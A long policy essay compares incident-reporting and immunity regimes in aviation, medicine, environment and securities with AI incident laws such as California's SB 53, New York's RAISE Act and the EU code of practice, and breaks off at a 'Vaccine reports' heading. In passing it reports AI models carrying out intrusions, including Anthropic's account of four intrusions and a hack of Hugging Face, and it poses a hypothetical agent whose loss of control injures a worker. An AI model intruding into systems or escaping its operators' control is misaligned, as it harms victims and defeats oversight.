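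Reported releases of the chemicals tracked from the beginning fell by more than 40 percent between 1988 and the late 1990s. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall as evidence that publicity works. That is plausible because residents and journalists could now name the largest polluter in a county, and some managers were seeing their own waste figures for the first time.

But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and during the same years the Environmental Protection Agency ran a separate program that asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases and off-site transfers of 17 chemicals. Facilities usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower reported releases even when actual releases haven't changed. No comparable national figures exist from before 1987, so it is hard to know whether releases were already declining.

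The thresholds can exaggerate a decline as well. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases the same share, or about 2,860 pounds. Its releases have fallen by less than 5 percent, but the plant no longer has to report the solvent, so its reported releases fall to zero. The cause of the overall decline therefore remains disputed. Disclosure probably contributed, but one can't tell how much from the raw figures.

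An AI framework would be harder to use in this way even if publicity explained the whole decline. Anyone can rank factories by pounds of a given chemical. Frontier developers choose their own tests and risk tiers and describe them largely in prose, so readers have no common unit for ranking companies by risk.

### The regimes compared

The last row shows SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents.

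| Regime | Trigger | Non-admission clause | Use limit | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug side effects** | Serious, unexpected event in a patient, whatever the cause | Yes | None | FDA; public, without names of patients, doctors or hospitals |
| **Devices (manufacturer)** | Device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so next time | Yes | None | FDA; public, with redactions |
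| **Devices (hospital)** | Device may have contributed to death or serious injury | Yes | No use in private civil suits, unless knowingly false | Manufacturer, and FDA for deaths; hospital's identity usually protected |
| **Product hazards** | Information that reasonably supports finding a rule violation, hazardous defect or unreasonable risk | Yes | Some criminal cases only | Commission; key facts can become public after staff review |
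| **Air accidents** | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or listed incident | No, but the investigation's purpose excludes blame | NTSB's report barred from damages suits | NTSB; its final report is public |
| **Critical infrastructure (CIRCIA)** | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident occurred | No | Broad, in court and in regulation | CISA and other federal agencies |
| **Securities (SEC)** | Company decides a cyber incident is material | No | None, apart from a limited safe harbor for late filing | Public |
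| **Data breaches (GDPR)** | Breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | No | None in the GDPR; Germany adds one | Regulator; people affected, if risk is high |
| **Toxic releases** | Use of a listed chemical above a threshold | No | None | Public |
| **AI incidents (SB 53)** | Listed incident, mostly with death or injury | No | None | Office of Emergency Services; other agencies it chooses |

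Reports under the SEC rules and the Toxics Release Inventory have little protection in court, but they exist to inform the public. CIRCIA keeps reports confidential and also protects the organizations that file them. SB 53 is unusual because it keeps incident reports from the public but does not protect the developer if a plaintiff or another agency obtains one.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

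SB 53 does not name any of these regimes as its model, but the California report on frontier AI that informed it recommended "adverse event reporting", a term long used in medicine. The EU's AI Act refers to the medical device rules only to avoid duplicate reports about devices that contain AI, not as a source for its duties on frontier models. New York's 72-hour deadline and "reasonable belief" test closely resemble CIRCIA's wording. The resemblance may well be deliberate, but similar wording doesn't prove it. The comparisons with kites, factories and cockpit recordings are only analogies.

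The older regimes also depend on definitions that took a long time to settle. ICAO's definition of an accident is precise enough to exclude small dents in an aircraft's skin and minor damage from hail or bird strikes. The FDA publishes a manual of codes for device problems. AI has no equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act leaves even "loss of control" undefined.

There is also no accepted baseline for what a model should be expected to do. A drug's label largely determines which serious events need an urgent report. A model's system card could perhaps serve the same purpose, with developers reporting dangerous behavior that the card did not describe. That would encourage developers to list more warnings, as drug companies already have an incentive to do, but it would at least give a regulator something definite to check.

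The lack of an independent investigator is probably a bigger difference, because a promise not to use an investigation to assign blame means little if nobody investigates. The NTSB can publish its findings without an airline's permission. SB 53 does not create a body of engineers to reconstruct what happened. METR could review Anthropic's risk assessment only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind its later work.

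Frontier AI also has very few companies that could file reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States, while the FDA receives device reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals across the country. An agency with only a handful of reports can't use them to notice that one model of pump fails more often than others, so it has to learn from individual cases. The small number of companies also makes anonymity harder to protect. If California's annual summary mentioned one incident in which a model injured a warehouse worker, anyone who followed the industry could probably guess the developer.

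There is also no equivalent of the hospital, which sees the harm, must report it and has no reason to protect the manufacturer. SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports but doesn't require businesses that use frontier models to do so. A legislature could require large users, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious incidents to both the developer and the state. That would give the state a second account of what happened, though many of these users would have little idea why the model behaved as it did.

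One advantage of having few reporters is that an office receiving three reports a year can read each one closely and call the engineers involved, if it has staff who know what to ask.

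## Do people report more when a report cannot be used to punish them?

People probably do report more when they have immunity, but the evidence is weaker than supporters of immunity tend to suggest. The longest record comes from American aviation. Regulators offered immunity in 1968, withdrew it at the end of 1971 and offered a narrower version in 1975, but something else also changed each time.

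### The near miss study of 1968

From 1959, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report near midair collisions voluntarily, but it suspected that many kept quiet because they had broken a rule and feared enforcement. In *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the circular that opened a one-year study, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The promise covered the other pilot and the air traffic controller as well as the person who reported, and it made no exception for deliberate violations. Anyone who reported could also ask the FAA in writing to keep the report and the names from the public.

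The FAA later extended the policy to the end of 1971 to measure the effect of changes it had made after the study, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). It then ended the immunity because later reports had confirmed the original findings and it saw no further need for the protection, according to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

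Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the number of reports then "fell dramatically" and that the FAA abandoned the program because it received too few to be useful. This would be good evidence for immunity if he gave figures, but he doesn't. His source is 1979 congressional testimony from aviation groups defending a later immunity scheme. He also says the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, but it lasted four years.

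Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. During the study, pilots could mail in a postage-free form. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) cancelled that form on the same day that the immunity ended, so reporting became less convenient as well as riskier. But the agency still promised that its response to reports would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature", so pilots who trusted that promise lost less protection than it might seem.

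### What counts can and cannot show

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 20% of them, or 200. The next year, immunity raises the share to 40% while better procedures cut the near misses to 800. Reports rise by 60%, to 320, although flying has become safer. Someone who sees only the number of reports can't tell whether flying has become safer or more dangerous.

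The number of recorded reports can also change because of record-keeping, even when what pilots do and report stays the same. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes what happened after the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981. The FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near miss reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. A consumer group then obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the national database. With better record-keeping, the FAA eventually raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589.

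Near miss reports also don't track collisions very well. Pilots and crew filed 758 in 1985, more than in the year before, but the 24 midair collisions that year were the second-lowest total in 20 years. The FAA set no minimum distance for a near miss and counted any encounter that a pilot believed was one. *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by the congressional auditors at the GAO, adds that only reported incidents are known.

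Reports may also come mostly from places where fewer accidents happen. Most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 midair collisions happened in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Perhaps pilots near a large airport were more likely to notice each other, or had a controller to tell. Whatever the reason, a regulator that relied on the reports alone would have paid too little attention to airports without air traffic control.

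Comparing the number of reports before and after a new reporting system starts can show that people used it, but can't by itself show that they reported because they had immunity or that anyone was safer as a result.

### NASA as the recipient

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to tell other airlines, according to a NASA paper on confidential reporting, *ASRS*.

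The FAA responded in May 1975 with a program for reporting any safety problem. It waived discipline for those who reported in time and for others involved, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Aviation groups mostly opposed the program because they didn't trust the FAA, which could still punish their members. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

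NASA's staff read each report, call the author if they need more detail, and then remove the names and anything else that would identify the people involved. They send the author back the part of the form with their name on it as proof of filing. The FAA receives the safety information without learning who supplied it.

Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The earlier program and NASA's both waived discipline, so the waiver can't explain the increase. The most obvious change was who received the reports, although pilots' and controllers' organizations had also agreed to recommend NASA's system to their members.

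In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard distinguishes two protections that people often call immunity. One is a use limit, which stops the FAA from using a report, or anything learned from it, to punish someone. The other is a waiver, which protects a pilot from a penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation elsewhere. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, a controller notices, and the pilot files a report with NASA. The FAA could still fine the pilot on the controller's evidence if there were only a use limit, but not if there were a waiver. Reynard, who directed NASA's system, thought a system might conceivably succeed without a waiver but considered a use limit "essential". The jump in 1976 fits that view fairly well.

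In 1979 FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond proposed to abolish the waiver, saying that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the agency completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

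Under a compromise in effect since July 1979, the Aviation Safety Reporting System's waiver of penalties protects only the person who files a report, instead of everyone involved. The FAA can also put a violation on the pilot's record, even when it can't impose a fine or suspend a license.

Reporting increased, although defenders of the broad waiver had warned that reports would dwindle without it. The system received more than 5,000 reports a year in its first three years and about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual figure as more than 10,000 a month.

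The growth in reports doesn't prove that narrowing the waiver did no harm, since air traffic also grew. Each person now needs a separate report to qualify for the waiver, so two pilots in the same cockpit both have a reason to file. Eisenbraun expected this to keep the number of reports up.

NASA concedes that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable". Particular cases are more persuasive than the totals. In the 1970s, a pilot reported that controllers near Las Vegas had cleared him down to 3,500 feet at night. He later learned that the minimum safe altitude in that area was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. Frontier AI will produce few reports, so it's encouraging that two were enough to bring about this change.

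### Denmark's compulsory system

NASA's system is voluntary, but in 2001 Denmark's parliament required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment when they did. Parliament also made it an offense to breach a report's confidentiality, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

Under the new system, Danish air traffic controllers' reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, reported that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Comparing those totals is misleading because the earlier reports covered only losses of separation, while the new system also covered many other events.

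That is still about three times as many, and air traffic can't have tripled in a year. The Danish figures are probably the best evidence from aviation that legal protection leads people to report incidents they had been hiding. But the law introduced protection, confidentiality and a broader duty to report at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Hospitals

A legal duty to report may achieve little when the people it covers don't recognize what they are supposed to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared medical records with incident reports and found that staff had entered only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients into their own hospital's reporting system.

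A second study that year looked at state reporting systems, many of them mandatory. About 12% of harmful events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only about 1%. Fear of punishment was probably not the main reason, because the hospitals' internal systems had missed most of these events too. Staff often had not realized that an event was reportable.

Immunity does not lead people to report events they haven't noticed. AI developers can also miss events, as Anthropic did when its first search of its transcripts missed an incident. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, and therefore no violation to hide.

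There is also little evidence that more reports alone reduce injuries. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no significant correlation between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. A hospital may file many reports because it has more accidents or because its staff are more candid, and these would push the correlation in opposite directions. The study is a good reason not to judge a hospital, or an AI developer, by the number of reports it files, but it doesn't show that reporting is useless.

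### What a waiver does to deterrence

Bond complained that a pilot who could escape a penalty by filing a form had less reason to obey the rules. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) and found that the state can reward people for reporting their own violations without weakening deterrence, but only if it still imposes some penalty on them.

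Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $10 million. Its expected fine is $1 million. If the state lets companies report themselves and pay $1 million instead, breaking the rule still costs $1 million on average, but a company that dislikes risk will prefer to report and pay the certain amount. The table shows what happens if 100 companies break the rule.

| | No self-reporting | Self-reporters pay $1 million | Self-reporters pay nothing |
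|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations the state learns about** | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| **Fines collected** | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| **Expected fine for breaking the rule** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

In the middle column, the state collects the same amount, learns about every violation and doesn't have to investigate companies that have already confessed. It must still investigate the others often enough to keep the chance of being caught at 10%, or nobody would report.

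Charging no fine for self-reported violations would produce the same number of reports at first, but it would also encourage violations. If skipping a required safety check saves a company $600,000, an expected fine of $1 million is enough to make it do the check. But if companies that report themselves pay no fine, the company can skip the check, report itself and keep the $600,000.

This is a good reason for aviation waivers to exclude deliberate acts. A pilot who misreads a chart has not weighed the fine against the benefit, so waiving the fine loses little deterrence. The threat of a fine might make some pilots check the chart twice, but they already have a strong reason to avoid a crash. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule to save time, however, could plan in advance to file a report and escape the fine, and the airline that handed out blank forms came close to this kind of planning.

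The FAA's conditions, as Reynard describes them, address most of the problem. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years and must file the report within 10 days. Using the waiver also has a small drawback for the pilot. The FAA can record the violation even when it waives the penalty, so the pilot may not qualify for another waiver for five years.

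Reynard gives a simpler reason to exclude crimes and accidents, which is that NASA's staff would be putting themselves above the law if they withheld evidence of them. They therefore send those reports, with the names attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

A waiver copied from NASA's aviation reporting system would cover very little of what California's SB 53 requires developers to report, because NASA's system excludes accidents. It mostly protects reports of events that did no serious harm, whereas three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require actual harm. Two require death or injury, and the third, harm from a catastrophic risk, can also consist of massive property damage.

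### From pilots to companies

SB 53 also differs from the rule in Kaplow and Shavell's example in that it fines a large developer for failing to report an incident, not for having one. Suppose a developer expects a report to add $5 million to its legal costs and thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $100,000, and a developer that cared only about money would not report. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to make financial sense, unless the law made reporting less costly.

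A waiver would probably protect a company less than it protects a pilot. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so its promise not to do so removes much of what the pilot fears. A company also faces possible claims from injured people, investors, customers and other regulators, and no single agency can waive them all. According to NASA's paper, when an airline runs its own reporting program, fear of liability can distort what people say even with limited immunity, and the airline may be tempted to suppress unflattering information.

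A pilot also describes a mistake from memory, often in detail, and may have been frightened by it, while a company's report passes through managers and lawyers who were not there. Reynard thought mandatory systems may collect more reports, but that these tend to be superficial, partly because the people writing them are unsure how the government will use them. California's short incident form could easily have this result. The closest thing in SB 53 to NASA's reporting system is its protection against retaliation for employees who work on safety risks and disclose serious dangers, but California has no staff like NASA's to remove the names and warn other developers.

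Environmental law has a waiver for companies, and its design is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so the company that saved $600,000 by skipping a check would have to give it back. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

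### Reporting by AI developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It separates choices that the aviation programs made together: who receives reports, whether reporting is mandatory, whether near misses count and whether reporters are anonymous. A legislature could, for example, require that injuries be reported to a regulator and let a body without enforcement powers collect voluntary reports of near misses.

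Kolt and colleagues suggest an incentive other than immunity. Developers would receive safety information from other developers only if they contributed their own, and commercially sensitive details about how they build their models would go only to the government. This might work well for a problem that several developers share, such as the faulty test environment that affected Anthropic. It would do less to encourage a company to report an embarrassing failure if rivals would learn a lot from the report and the company would learn nothing new.

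The contents of a report matter too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep and supply logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. An investigator would learn far more from these than from the plain summary on California's form.

Developers already disclose much without any promise of immunity. Several leading companies told the US government in 2023 that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and most now publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic has published an account of four intrusions by its models, and OpenAI described the July 2026 hack after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Concern for reputation, the conscience of staff, and the knowledge that a victim could disclose an incident first may explain some of this.

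But these examples don't show what share of incidents developers disclose, because nobody can count the incidents that companies chose not to publish. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports by 2024, doesn't provide that share either. Kolt and colleagues note that it covers only tangible harms from systems already in use, so it leaves out near misses and failures inside a company.

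A new law could also make the numbers harder to interpret. Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control would no longer have to cause injury to be reportable, so reports would probably rise even if developers were no more willing to file them. As in Denmark, a fair comparison would count only the kinds of incident that developers had to report before the Act.

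## Can a report still count against the company that files it?

A report can usually still count against the company that files it. The reporting and penalty provisions of the three state AI laws don't state that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and they don't prevent reports from being used in court. The European code of practice does include such a statement, but only in its introduction, and no judge has to follow the code because it is voluntary.

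### Admission, evidence and secrecy in the AI laws

| | Statement that a report is no admission | Limit on use in court | Secrecy | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | None | None | Incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports exempt from public records law | Existing claims preserved |
| **New York (RAISE Act)** | None in the reporting and penalty sections, but large developers may blame others | None in those sections | Incident reports and internal risk summaries exempt | No new right to sue |
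| **Illinois** | None | None | Similar to California, plus unredacted audits and auditors' notes | No new right to sue; existing claims preserved |
| **FRONTIER Act (July version)** | None | None | Confidential channel for incident reports; explicit exemption only for assessors' material | General state law preserved; assessors immune |
| **EU code of practice** | Yes, in the introduction | None | Authorities owe confidentiality under the AI Act | Left to other laws |

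In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the California Legislature explains that it adopted its secrecy rule because publishing these reports could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. The rule's purpose was not to protect developers from lawsuits.

New York comes closest to a non-admission clause. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), nothing in the RAISE Act prevents a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for an alleged harm. A developer that reports an injury can still blame, for example, a customer who set up the agent badly. But the developer could have argued this without the clause, and the clause doesn't stop the injured person from showing the report to a jury.

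A report stays exempt from New York's public records law when the state office passes it to another agency, so journalists still can't demand a copy. But according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General. The Attorney General may well receive a copy, and is the official most likely to sue over it because that office enforces the act.

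The signed Illinois act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, has the longest list of exemptions and a probable drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 preserves existing legal remedies and doesn't concern employees.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a different gap. It restricts incident reports to government staff who need them, but it explicitly exempts only outside assessors' reports and supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold an incident report, an agency would probably have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

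In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice recognize that "the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", according to the introduction to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal accepts that the Commission's position is clear but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

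The doubt is reasonable because an injured person hasn't signed the code and a national court will apply its own rules of evidence. The code's no-admission sentence also covers wrongdoing but not causation. A final report under the code must include an analysis of the incident's root cause, including what the model produced and how any safeguards failed. California's short form requires no such analysis. A European report is therefore likely to be far more useful to a plaintiff, even though the European code, unlike California's rules, includes a no-admission sentence.

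The Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some hiring software, has a broader disclaimer. Under *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), filing does not represent a conclusion that the report is accurate, that the system failed or that it caused the incident. In the next line, the company affirms that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge. A company can honestly make both statements while it is still investigating, but an opposing lawyer would probably quote both in court.

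### How a report reaches a courtroom

In the earlier example, a developer lost control of the agent running an ice rink's refrigeration, and an ammonia leak then hurt a skating coach. The developer reported to California that this loss of control injured someone, and the coach sues for $300,000.

American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. But federal and California rules let a party use its opponent's statements, so the coach can generally show the report to the jury. The report doesn't bind the developer, which can still call the expert who blames a corroded valve. The jury then has to choose between the expert and the developer's first account. SB 53 lets the developer amend its report, but the original would still exist, and the change might look suspicious.

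A judge can exclude a report if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. An early report that is mostly guesswork is a good candidate for exclusion. Courts also generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Many courts don't extend this rule to a company's analysis of what went wrong, so the jury might read the report explaining why the developer's old stop command failed but never hear about the new one.

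The coach first has to obtain the report. California exempts it from public records requests, but that exemption does not create a privilege that would let the developer withhold it in litigation. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, the coach can ask the developer for its copy. The judge can order the coach's lawyers to keep the report confidential, but they can still use it.

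The engineers' messages and analysis behind a filed report may be more damaging than the report itself. The law protects legal advice and documents prepared for litigation, so companies often have their lawyers commission an investigation, but this doesn't always keep the findings protected. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to give an outside firm's report on the breach to customers who were suing. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the firm was already under contract for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with four regulators and about 50 employees. A legal duty to report gives an AI developer an ordinary business reason to investigate, which makes it harder for the developer to claim that it investigated only because it expected a lawsuit.

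#### Frameworks as evidence of care

A published framework can also become evidence against the developer. If the developer promised to test its stop command in every industrial setting and skipped refrigeration, the coach can offer the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The coach may also be able to use California's evidence code, under which courts presume negligence when someone breaks a statute and so causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. A large developer that breaks its framework also breaks SB 53. It would have a good argument that the act is meant to prevent catastrophes, not one person's lung injury, but the question appears to be open.

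The developer can also defend itself with its framework by showing that it made demanding promises and kept them. Because its rivals must publish frameworks too, each side can compare them. If four competitors run a test that this developer omits, the opposing lawyer has a strong argument and no longer needs an insider to make it.

#### False safety statements

A false disclosure can itself be unlawful. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but under other laws investors can sue a company that deceived them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers.

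California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. They can often base such a claim on another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. SB 53 does not mention court orders under the Unfair Competition Law, so a private plaintiff might try to obtain one over a false safety statement. A non-admission clause would not help the developer, because the plaintiff would be suing over the statement itself.

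### European evidence rules from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If the coach worked at a rink in Lyon, the case might go like this:

1. The coach presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. An incident report that has become public could help.
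2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the coach proves an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
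4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the coach need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

A developer therefore has little to gain by refusing to hand over its incident report. The AI Act requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own copy. The directive's introduction includes something like a non-admission clause for recalls, which do not by themselves create a presumption that a product is defective, but it has no equivalent for incident reports.

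Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for personal injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it after the July intrusion. Older models remain under the previous rules unless a developer substantially modifies them, which can make them legally new products.

### A lawsuit based on executives' warnings

Public warnings can also be used in court, even if no law required them. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). The complaint cites cyberattacks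 by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that their complaint lists five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves. When the article appeared on November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

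The warnings are probably admissible, since executives generally speak for their companies. They are good evidence that the companies knew about a risk but much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and they don't show that developing it is illegal.

The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can do this by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which may be enough to let the case proceed. But a judge seems unlikely to halt an industry under a general business statute, especially after the Legislature considered frontier AI specifically in 2025 and chose to require disclosure.

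The suit does show that developers are in an awkward position. A company may violate SB 53 if it plays down a catastrophic risk, but if it describes the risk candidly, it may be quoted in a complaint. Protecting mandatory reports from being used against the company would not solve this, because the executives issued their warnings publicly and voluntarily.

### Trading disclosure for protection

Some legislators would reward disclosure with protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve their clients. Clients could not sue the developer over a product's error if the developer had published the model's specifications and explained its known failures and proper uses. They could still sue the professional.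 The developer would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important failure, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

Illinois considered a broader version in 2026. Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The act that Governor Pritzker signed in July also requires publication, but leaves existing legal claims intact.

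The best argument for offering protection in exchange for disclosure is that penalties for silence are weak. As an earlier example showed, a report can expose a developer to legal costs far greater than what it risks by keeping quiet, so protection gives it a reason to disclose. Also, if a developer discloses that its model misreads certain scans, doctors can check those scans, which the developer cannot do.

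A company can disclose a danger without reducing it. Suppose a model often misses wrist fractures in children, which will cause $10 million in harm, and the developer could fix it for $2 million. If patients can sue the developer, it should fix the model. Under the RISE Act, it could instead add a paragraph about wrist fractures to its documentation and leave doctors to deal with the consequences. Doctors and their insurers might then refuse to use the model until the developer fixed it, but only if they read the documentation and had a better product to switch to.

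The Illinois bill lacked even this safeguard. People hurt in a disaster may never have used the model, so they could not have read the warnings or chosen another product. American vaccine law also restricts lawsuits against manufacturers, but it compensates people without proof of fault, through a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. The Illinois bill would have taken away claims without creating a similar fund.

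Limiting how the report can be used against the developer seems better than granting immunity for the incident. It would reduce the legal risk of reporting, as the federal law on cyberattacks is meant to do, while the developer would still pay for the harm. The coach would lose access to one document but could still demand the agent's logs. Evidence from aviation suggests that such protection probably helps, though a company might respond differently from a pilot.

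#### Immunity for outside assessors

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give immunity to the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers' precautions, but not to the developers. Nobody could sue an assessor for losses from a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and drugs.

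The immunity applies only above the bill's catastrophic threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which leads to odd results. An assessor that carelessly approved a model's safeguards would be immune if the model killed 60 people, but might face a lawsuit if it injured one person. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the assessor, even if the assessor had lied in its report.

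Protecting assessors from the largest claims is sensible because a small firm could not insure itself against them, and few firms would do the work if one mistake could bankrupt the business. Victims could still sue the developer, possibly using the assessor's report as evidence. But an assessor with little to fear from a lawsuit has less reason to be thorough, so its care would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke its license.

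### When the public reads a report as blame

A report can hurt a company even if it never reaches a court. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A company had to report even if a careless human driver had hit its stationary car from behind.

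The agency published its first figures in June 2022. Over roughly ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90. The agency warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of cars or the distance they traveled, and that companies differed in how they learned of crashes. Many headlines still led with Tesla's total.

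Tesla's cars could send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers relied more on customer complaints, so the manufacturer with the best information could look the most dangerous. Tesla also had the agency withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information, which removed details that might have shown that another driver was responsible.

Still, the suspicion of Tesla had some basis. Federal investigators examined hundreds of crashes individually, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The totals could not establish whether it did, but crash reports helped investigators decide what to examine.

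A misleading report can also cause a company more legal trouble than the crash itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to the federal agency left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reporting and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge that it had filed a false report.

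#### Vaccine reports

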